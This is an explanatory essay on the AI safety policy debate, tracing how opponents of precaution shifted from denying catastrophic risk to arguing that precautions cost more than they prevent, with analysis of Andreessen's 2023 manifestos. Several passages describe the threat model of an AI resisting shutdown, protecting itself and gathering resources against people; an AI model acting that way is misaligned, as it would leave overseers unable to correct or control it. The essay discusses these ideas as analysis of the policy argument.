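# From denying AI risk to arguing that precaution costs more than the risk

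## What denial and the cost argument each claim

The debate over AI safety policy is about whether governments and companies should limit, delay or attach conditions to the most capable AI systems, because those systems might one day do catastrophic harm. Opponents of such limits have mainly made two arguments. The first, denial, is that catastrophe is not a serious possibility. The second, the cost argument, is that the limits would do more damage than they prevent, which people can argue whether or not they think the danger is real. Denial was the usual public argument before 2023, but many opponents have since moved to the cost argument.

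Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, still makes the older argument, which denies the risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the newer cost argument in a manifesto of October 2023. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented a form of murder.

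LeCun and Andreessen would probably oppose many of the same AI bills, but they make quite different claims. LeCun predicts how machines will behave, so evidence about the behaviour of AI systems could refute his claim. Andreessen's claim is about the effects of a policy, and it could be true even if AI were rather dangerous, provided that the technology saved more people than it endangered.

### Advanced AI, superintelligence and existential risk

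Advanced AI has no agreed definition, but in practice the term refers to the largest general-purpose models, which can write, program and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Lawmakers who need a threshold have based it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations (ten million billion billion) and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

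Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would only roughly match them across a wide range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that meets this second test is dangerous by definition, so a company that wanted to escape the ban would have to argue that its model isn't superintelligence.

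In this debate, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its size. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that no one could ever end. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to restrict the term to extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate mean by it, and they describe two routes to it. The first is accident and misuse. For example, an AI model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon. The second comes from the AI's own goals. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If such a system were far more capable than its makers, they might be unable to correct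 it.

A precaution is any measure that limits, delays or conditions the development or release of AI in order to reduce possible harm.

### The inequality behind the dispute

A precaution is worth taking when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Here p₀ is the probability of the harm without the measure, p₁ is the probability with it, and H is the size of the harm. C is the cost of the measure in money, lives and ground lost to a rival company or country. Few people in the dispute write this formula down, but most of their claims concern one of its terms.

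For example, suppose an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people has a 1 percent probability, and a rule would cut that to 0.9 percent. The rule would then prevent eight million deaths on average (0.001 times eight billion). If it also delayed new medicines and five million people died as a result, it would still be worth having. If the delay caused twenty million deaths, the rule would not be worth having, even though the risk of catastrophe is the same.

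The left side depends on how much a measure changes the probability. A measure that leaves a 20 percent danger at 20 percent is worth nothing. The starting probability, p₀, matters only because the reduction cannot exceed it. This limit gives flat denial its force. Flat denial is the claim that serious harm from advanced AI is so unlikely or so distant that no precaution is needed. If p₀ is one in a million, even a perfect precaution against extinction prevents only 8,000 deaths on average. Any measure that causes more deaths than that fails, so there is no need to calculate how well it would work or what else it would do.

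Even a one-in-a-million risk that AI kills everyone can justify some precautions. A modest reporting duty that removed a tenth of that risk would prevent 800 deaths on average. American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about 10 million dollars per life saved (the "value of a statistical life"), so the duty would be worth up to 8 billion dollars. To rule out cheap precautions as well as expensive ones, a denier must claim that the probability is well below one in a million or that the catastrophe cannot happen.

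LeCun says something close to that. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that at a press event in Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that no all-powerful AI could suddenly appear and rule humanity, because progress comes gradually and in separate fields. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, given appropriate safety standards. That is a claim about p₁, the danger once precautions are in place. A low p₁ doesn't show that the standards are unnecessary, and jets are safe in large part because regulators can ground them.

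The cost-of-precaution argument does not specify p₀. It claims that a safety measure would cost more than the risk it reduces. People who make it may concede no risk, some for argument's sake, a little, or a lot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concedes a lot. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He reaches this conclusion by counting only the interests of people who already exist, which takes future generations out of H, and by treating the deaths that occur while the world waits as part of the cost of waiting.

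Even so, Bostrom does not oppose every precaution. In the fuller abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends, for many settings of his models, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns, in a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he has left out important factors, so the paper does not settle which timing would be best all things considered.

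C is also a forecast. Nobody has yet seen the cures that a delay would postpone, so an estimate of them needs a probability, as an estimate of catastrophe does. Andreessen gives none when he writes that deceleration *will* cost lives. Lost position can enter the calculation twice. If a rule lets a more reckless rival get ahead, it may raise the probability of catastrophe, which shrinks the left side. The lost lead may also be a loss in its own right, which belongs in C. Adding the same danger of catastrophe to C would count it twice.

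### Small risk, useless measure, excessive cost

The inequality can fail because the risk is small, because the measure does not reduce it, or because the measure costs too much. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a speaker can hold any one without the others.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a version of the small-risk claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he also writes that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. A claim that the risk is small is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a harm and a date. Marcus's version is compatible with precautions against lesser harms.

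Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes the danger of AI very seriously and now wants to slow AI down, but he makes the useless-measure claim about the pause some people proposed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and he compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models would greatly reduce the risk. His case against the 2023 pause seems too quick, because laboratory research was only one possible use of the time. Legislators could have used a head start, however little researchers could have learned from the models of 2023.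 Amodei himself complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI changes out of recognition in the years Congress can take to pass a law.

The Blaze Media opinion column *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) is an example of the excessive-cost claim. The columnist grants that "AI poses real risks" but objects that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new competitors, and that an international regime might import foreign limits on speech. Neither objection depends on the size of the risk. But the columnist also points out that GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019, did not destroy civilization. This is closer to the small-risk claim, and it is weak evidence for it because, by the columnist's own account, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam.

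Other speakers combine the claims more openly. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and, in the same series of posts, that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. That day he also told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who want to stop it, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026). These claims are compatible, but if the danger is a hoax, even the smallest cost is enough reason to reject a precaution, without any appeal to economic gains or rivalry with China. Those arguments matter only to a listener who does not fully believe the denial, and they would still apply if the denial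 were shown to be false. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, combined two claims much more carefully in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She said that extinction by AI is very unlikely and that focusing on it draws attention away from present problems. The second claim also describes a cost, and someone could accept it while thinking extinction quite likely.

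Supporters of precaution make the matching mistake when they go straight from a large danger to a particular remedy. In Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, Sanders says that a driver racing towards a cliff hits the brakes. The comparison depends on two assumptions, that the brakes work and that braking does little harm, and a high p₀ doesn't establish either.

The three claims are older than the present argument. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of objections to AI safety work, and most fit easily under one of the three. For example, "Superintelligence is Impossible" is about the size of the risk, "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" is about whether measures work, and the complaint that safety work only slows research down, which Yampolskiy classes as bias, is about cost. He also counts people who accept the danger but do not act on it as implicit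 deniers. By that definition anyone who makes the cost argument is a denier, which assumes that acting is worth the cost, the very point in dispute. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who more usefully distinguishes denial from "deflection", in which a critic admits the problem but argues against trying to solve it.

### From a reporting duty to a global ban

All of this applies to one measure at a time, and the word "precaution" covers very different measures. The lighter ones include laws that make developers disclose information, export controls on chips, and the collection of data on how AI affects jobs. Amodei said in June 2026 that he and many other safety advocates had been asking for these measures, but that they were not enough. They mainly help governments see what is coming and react faster, so they cost little and, on their own, probably remove little of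 the risk.

By November Amodei was asking for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a general power to govern the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for an initial 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. He would apply the law only to companies at the frontier. This answers much of the Blaze columnist's worry about small competitors, though a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would still have to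 follow all the rules.

Amodei continues to reject a halt. He calls it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes that careful developers can make it safe. In his view, the danger depends on how people build and govern AI. If he is right, a measure that changes how companies build could greatly reduce the risk with only a short delay. He has an interest in that conclusion because he runs a company that sells these systems, and he has yet to support his prediction that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

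Sanders and Casar go further, and the precautions in their bill would impose quite different burdens. Developers of advanced AI would need federal approval before deploying a system for as long as the law lasts. Before that, they would have to stop training and modifying such systems until the new department had staff and rules, a delay of unknown length. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so the United States would lose the benefits of anything it covered unless safer systems could supply them. OpenAI, by contrast, has described limits that would rise as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further still, calling in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* for an immediate and indefinite international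 moratorium on frontier development.

By writing "any deceleration," Andreessen treats every policy in this range alike. But an estimate of how many people would die because of an indefinite moratorium doesn't apply to a 60-day wait, and it has almost no bearing on a duty to report incidents. Similarly, even if a worldwide ban would remove most of the danger, that isn't evidence that a disclosure law would remove any of it.

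## Flat denial before 2023, and who changed position

AI researchers were telling the public not to worry about catastrophe long before there were AI bills to oppose. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever smarter computers. The panel, whose conclusions Yampolskiy quotes, doubted both the explosion and any large-scale loss of human control. Over the next few years several well-known scientists and engineers argued along similar lines in essays and interviews. They did not all deny the same thing, and each denial is open to different evidence.

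### The denials, 2011 to 2016

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" that AI would not overtake people soon. They were attacking the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would outrun all human abilities by about 2045 (the "singularity"). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they held that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in scientific detail, copy a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch, and were unlikely to manage any of these by 2045. Allen and Greaves expected brain science to stay slow because of a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. They supposed that a singularity might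 happen one day, but that it would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). The next week Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen did not appear to have read the book whose title he was mocking.

If Allen and Greaves were right, a law on superintelligence could wait, but there would also be time for safety research, so their forecast alone does not settle policy. Developers have since built systems that write and program without any detailed understanding of the brain, so at least part of the route was easier than Allen and Greaves expected. But their conclusion was about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2045, and that date is still ahead.

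Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, could teach a machine to pick out pictures of cats, he wrote, but it could not teach it what a cat is or give it any intentions. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot in the world, and it does not know that people exist. A malevolent machine would need to have intent, to have dexterous hands or other tools, and to understand people well enough to outwit them. Brooks considered each of these much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight. He advised people to relax and "get on with inventing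 better and smarter AI".

Brooks cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than other people, and the predictions clustered 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. He concludes that "no one knows, they just guess", which is as good a reason to distrust his own estimate of "most likely, centuries" as to distrust a forecast of 20 years. He also assumes that a dangerous machine must be evil, but a machine with badly specified goals could do harm without malice.

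Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark of the period in February 2015. He said in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though people tend to remember the remark as a claim that the danger is absurd. He denied that it would happen soon, and he added a version of the useless-measure claim, saying the problem was so distant that he did not know how to work on it productively. As evidence, he cited machine translation programs, which had been trained on nearly every parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than a person who had read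 a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Ng repeated the Mars comparison a year later at a conference in San Francisco, as Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The comparison depends on knowing that the problem is far off. Anyone can check that Mars is empty, but the two sides disagreed about how far off superintelligence was. Yampolskiy raises another objection to this kind of argument. Safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI they are for, in which case a long wait is a reason to start early.

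The psychologist Steven Pinker argued mainly from motive. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thought people who fear a machine takeover are projecting onto intelligence a lust for dominance that natural selection gave to one species of primate. He also thought human-level AI improbable in practice, because economically useful machines, such as self-driving cars, do not need a whole human mind. He expected engineers to build in safeguards using the same common sense that went into table saws and automobiles, and saw no need for special rules.

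Much of Pinker's argument also depends on AI progress being slow. He says that the fear of a system trampling over its safeguards assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions, and he answers that progress is "hype-defyingly slow". That answer would fail if progress turned out to be fast. His other answer, that a machine would have no wish to disable a safeguard, doesn't depend on speed, but it overlooks the possibility that a safeguard gets in the way of the machine's goal. He also compares the scenario to the Y2K bug, the date fault that people feared would crash computers in 2000. The comparison is odd in an argument against worry, since programmers spent years repairing software before the date arrived.

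Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Paul Allen set up in 2014, partly to counter alarming messages about AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. In December 2014, in extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni said that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a machine would no more start acting for its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. He also denied that AI was advancing quickly, pointing out that no program could yet pass a fourth-grade science test. He was less absolute with Inverse, saying that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

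Later developments have weakened the calculator comparison most, because companies now sell autonomy as a feature. Etzioni was right that intelligence does not automatically bring autonomy, but developers add it because customers want software that finishes a job unsupervised.

Etzioni's list of articles at the University of Washington also shows that someone could deny the extinction risk and still support regulation. He published "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" in the New York Times in 2017, and in 2018 he wrote another article arguing that AI should be regulated. He later wrote an MIT Technology Review article on how to tell whether AI is about to destroy civilization. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists the warning signs he proposed, which people could use to check his forecast. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning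 problems. Brooks and Ng had offered no such list.

### The cost argument before 2023

Etzioni also argued briefly in his 2014 article that precaution could do harm. If unjustified fears led people to constrain AI, he wrote, they could lose advances that would benefit humanity "and even save lives". This argument added to his denial of the risk and depended on it, because it concerned fears he thought he had already shown to be unjustified.

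The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also combined the two and campaigned on them. ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. Its president, Robert Atkinson, justified the prize by saying that innovation raises living standards and improves health, and that too many people stubbornly oppose it. Other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that restricted automatic licence plate readers. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of a public vote. Atkinson told reporters that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites but had contributed to "feverish hand-wringing", according to The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists'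 like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.

Atkinson followed this with a report, *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (2016), which told policymakers to avoid slowing AI and to actively support its development and use, given its promise for economic growth. A month later, ITIF's *5 Myths About Future AI* (2016) warned that policymakers might "ratchet back the pace of progress" if they came to believe the critics. Opponents of AI bills make recognisably the same argument today, but in 2016 Atkinson presented the danger itself as a myth. On that view any slowdown would be pure loss, so he had no need to weigh the loss against the risk.

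Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the argument concisely in a live broadcast in July 2017, when he said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. He also denied the risk, calling the doomsday scenarios "irresponsible" (Lev-Ram, 2017, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*). His remark about cars equates any precaution with opposition to AI as a whole. Musk, the usual target of such remarks, did not oppose AI in that sense. ITIF itself had said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in advancing AI research, including safety research.

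Only Kurzweil made the cost argument while admitting the danger. In a December 2014 essay for Time, he wrote that people have a moral duty to realise AI's promise while controlling its perils. In the Wired interview *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he described three stages of thinking about powerful technologies: delight at the chance to end poverty and disease, then alarm that they may bring "even existential risks", and finally recognition of "a moral imperative to continue progress". Kurzweil, whose forecasts Allen and Greaves had set out to refute, expected superhuman AI sooner than any of the deniers did and conceded that it could be catastrophic. He was therefore making the later form of the cost argument, with the risk admitted, well before 2023.

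### What changed in 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write essays and working programs, and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam. Etzioni's fourth-grade science test was no longer useful as evidence. GPT-4 did not refute his claim about autonomy, because a model that passes exams may still have no aims of its own, but deniers who had relied on slow progress had much less to cite.

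Later that month more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning.

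The signatories weakened denial more than the sentence they signed, because earlier deniers had often pointed out that the worried people were outsiders. Brooks wrote of prominent people "who are in tech but not AI", and Ng contrasted them with "those of us shipping AI technology". By June 2023, several of the people shipping the most advanced AI had signed, so anyone who still denied the risk had to explain why the builders were wrong about their own systems.

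The statement is weak evidence about the size of the risk. It gives no probability and no account of how extinction would happen, and the signatories did not all mean the same thing. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and attackers can use a single flaw to attack every machine of the same type. But he agreed with Brooks that people would meet somewhat belligerent machines long before they met murderous ones, and so would see new dangers coming.

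Politicians were paying attention all the same. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that extinction risk "went mainstream" that year, and noted that the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document had both mentioned it. They did not welcome this, arguing that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it. By October the idea that AI might wipe out humankind was "the loudest perspective" in the debate, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues suggest this happened because ChatGPT brought a flood of interest and investment, and worry about accelerated development followed.

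### Who moved

There is no record of any of the deniers described above saying before 2023 that the danger was negligible and later that it is real but precaution costs too much.

Ng comes closest to making this shift, but his views hardly changed. At Baidu he had written in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that he saw no "realistic path" to AI threatening humanity. A week after the extinction statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, that "I struggle to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". The premise is the same, but the tone is more careful. He no longer mentions Mars, speaks of his respect for Hinton and other signatories, and promises to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. He also lists AI's benefits at greater length, including lives saved through better health care and safer cars, but he had been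 listing benefits for years. Even at Baidu he complained that fear of killer AI led policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". In 2023 the cost he had in mind was the neglect of other regulation, and his example was regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons when they could be passing rules on privacy, transparency and competition.

LeCun was still denying the risk in October 2026, as the previous section showed. The evidence on Pinker is second-hand, but it doesn't suggest that he changed position. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, counts him among the smartest "anti-doomers", and when Pinker appeared on the Honestly podcast in June 2024, his host promised a discussion of "the moral panic around AI", according to The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024). Allen died in 2018. The statements by Brooks, Etzioni, ITIF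 and Zuckerberg quoted above all date from before 2023, so they don't show whether any of the four later changed position.

The clearest changes of mind in this period came from people who take AI risk seriously. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had dropped that assumption and now called for precaution. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger a serious subject, argued in 2026 that waiting also leads to deaths. He had accepted that the danger is large before he made this argument, and he did not withdraw that view.

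Most of the people who made the cost argument prominent were new to the dispute. Andreessen, an investor, published his first long essay on the benefits of AI in June 2023, and Ng recommended it within days. President Trump, the Blaze columnist and many others came later. Some of the newcomers also denied the risk. In April 2023, RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* was already attacking safetyism while insisting that the doomsday scenarios rest on "questionable" assumptions, such as the idea that nobody can build safety measures into AI systems. Trump's "hoax" remark of 2026 has the same structure as Atkinson's report of 2016. The Blaze columnist, who grants that the risks are real, is closer to Kurzweil.

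Opponents of precaution therefore changed more as a group than as individuals. Even the group may have changed less than it seems. Only three of the three dozen or so headings in Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue concern what safety work costs or crowds out. In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues picked out the three most popular arguments against the existential-risk view, and the cost of precaution was not among them. The three were that the subject distracts from present harms, that the fault lies in human frailty, and that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, for example, describes red flags that would show when the danger had become more pressing, much as Etzioni had done. The absence of the cost argument from the 2025 list is only weak evidence against a shift, because Swoboda and colleagues were collecting reasons to doubt the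 danger, and someone can make the cost argument without doubting it.

Whether the old deniers changed their minds or newcomers replaced them affects what opponents can fairly say about each other. If the old deniers had switched, supporters of precaution could treat the switch as an admission that the evidence had proved them wrong. A newcomer who never denied the risk has made no such admission. Ng's failure to see a path to extinction is also no reason to accept or reject an investor's estimate of lives lost to delay.

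## The 2023 techno-optimist manifestos

Of the newcomers, Marc Andreessen probably did the most to popularise the argument that precaution costs more than the risk, but he also denied outright that AI could wipe people out. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reported that he did so because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed on 16 October. He had money at stake, as Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME cited.

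### "Why AI Will Save the World"

In the June essay, Andreessen first argues that intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, so a technology that adds to it should improve almost everything. He expects a patient tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, faster growth and new medicines. He then considers five fears about AI, rejects four as "not actually real", and accepts the fifth.

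The first fear is that AI will kill everyone. Andreessen calls this a "profound category error", meaning that it gives one kind of thing a trait that only another kind can have. Animals have motives because they evolved to compete. AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so in his view it cannot want anything and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Pinker had argued in 2015 that an intelligent machine need not want power. Andreessen's claim is stronger. If the idea makes no sense, the probability of a machine turning on people is zero, and no precaution against it could be worthwhile.

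But people who fear AI mostly don't claim that it will come alive. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave their usual reasoning in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). Whatever its goal, a very capable system would have a motive to protect itself and acquire resources, and people could get in the way of both. The system wouldn't need an inner life to act this way, just as a chess program defends its king without feeling anything.

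Human ownership and control do not rule out disaster either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who answered the essay point by point, observed that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite compassion but describes AI as mere code when he turns to the dangers. Andreessen could reply that he meant only compassionate behaviour, but then hostile behaviour would not need feelings behind it either. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone and objected only to the argument against that fear.

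Andreessen also asks what observation would falsify the belief in catastrophe, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The demand is fair, and the one-sentence extinction statement had not met it, but Andreessen does not meet it either. He names no behaviour by an AI system that would make him give up the category-error argument, whereas Etzioni, who also thought the danger remote, had published a list of warning signs. Andreessen spends much of the remaining space on motives, describing AI safety as an apocalypse cult with paid experts. Similar things could be said about an investor like him, but people's motives don't change the size of the risk.

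With the next three fears, he denies the harm and then argues that restricting AI would bring about something like it:

- **Harm to society.** Efforts to stop AI producing hateful or false material will slide into censorship, which he calls "an inevitability". He directs this at "AI alignment", but safety researchers also use that term for getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and the censorship argument does not touch that work.
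- **Jobs.** AI will not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, and that spending creates new work. If governments allow it to spread, it may cause the greatest boom in history.
- **Inequality.** Companies get rich by selling to as many customers as possible, so everyone gets the technology. He thinks inequality comes from sectors such as housing, education and health care, where government keeps new technology out, and that the real danger is not letting AI reduce it.

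This is how the cost argument comes into the essay. Andreessen adds it to the denial, as Atkinson had done in 2016.

One of Andreessen's arguments does not depend on denying the risk. Economists describe some reform movements as coalitions of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the sincere campaigners for American prohibition and the criminals who profited from it. Andreessen casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would welcome rules that keep out start-ups. He says bootleggers tend to win "even when the Baptists are right". His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks then grew much larger. He does not show that the act caused the growth. Even if he is right about who profits, a rule that enriches large companies may still reduce the risk. The harm to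 competition is then part of C, the cost of the measure, and should be weighed against whatever the rule prevents.

Misuse is the one fear he accepts. He writes that there is "no question" AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He still opposes a ban, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, and stopping them would take a world government that monitored every computer. That objection may work against a total ban, but it is weak against a reporting duty for a few large companies. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for example in cybersecurity and against biological attack.

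Andreessen seems not to notice how much he has conceded about misuse, one of the two routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe. The crimes he lists include their example of a small group making a biological weapon. His category-error argument covers only the other route, in which the AI pursues goals of its own. Making a bioweapon is already illegal, but prosecuting someone after a pandemic has started would not save many people. The remaining protection is defensive AI, which has to keep pace with the attackers. Andreessen is sure that it will but offers no evidence.

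Andreessen's last argument is that the "single greatest risk of AI" is China achieving global dominance in it, because the Communist Party wants to use AI to control populations and intends to export that model. He concludes that the West should pursue AI with "maximum force and speed". He can rank Chinese dominance first so easily only because he has ruled out extinction. Patel replied that much of the harm from China getting there first would come from its probable neglect of alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment in order to win would cause the same harm. Andreessen also says that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, which makes it hard to see how any country could keep a decisive lead, though the country with the most computing power might.

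He did allow that AI could end badly. Fortune reported that on another podcast, in July 2023, he discussed a possible authoritarian future as well as one in which nobody has to work. But in the authoritarian future, the danger comes from governments.

### "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives"

The October manifesto is a general defence of technology, and only a few lines of it are about AI. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He believes that everything good depends on growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He says AI can prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, "if we let it", so any slowdown in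 AI will lead to deaths. He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The passage got attention in Washington as well as in Silicon Valley. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's AI forum the following week, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

The word "any" makes the claim too strong. Slowing AI might lead to some deaths, and how many is a question for evidence. But every slowdown is a mistake only if none could prevent more deaths than it caused. That follows if the risk is zero, as he had argued in June. If the risk is real, some delays could save more lives than they lose, and the sentence gives no way to tell which. His strongest statement of the cost argument therefore also depends on denying the risk.

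A commentator in Fortune doubted that anyone wanted to slow down medical or scientific AI, and noted that AI could, in theory, take lives as well as save them. 404 Media likewise accused Andreessen of arguing against a straw man. These replies are largely fair, since the pause letter of March 2023 concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4. But exempting medical AI would not prevent all the harm from delay. Large general models may prove the most useful ones for medicine, and Buterin, who is far more worried about AI than Andreessen, warns that slowing even a single sector is risky because sectors depend on one another.

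Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is harder to defend. A murderer intends someone's death, while a legislator who delays a model because she thinks it is dangerous is trying to prevent deaths, even if she is wrong. If a mistaken delay that leads to deaths counted as murder, so would a mistaken release that does the same. Andreessen does not apply the word to developers, whom he calls heroes in the June essay.

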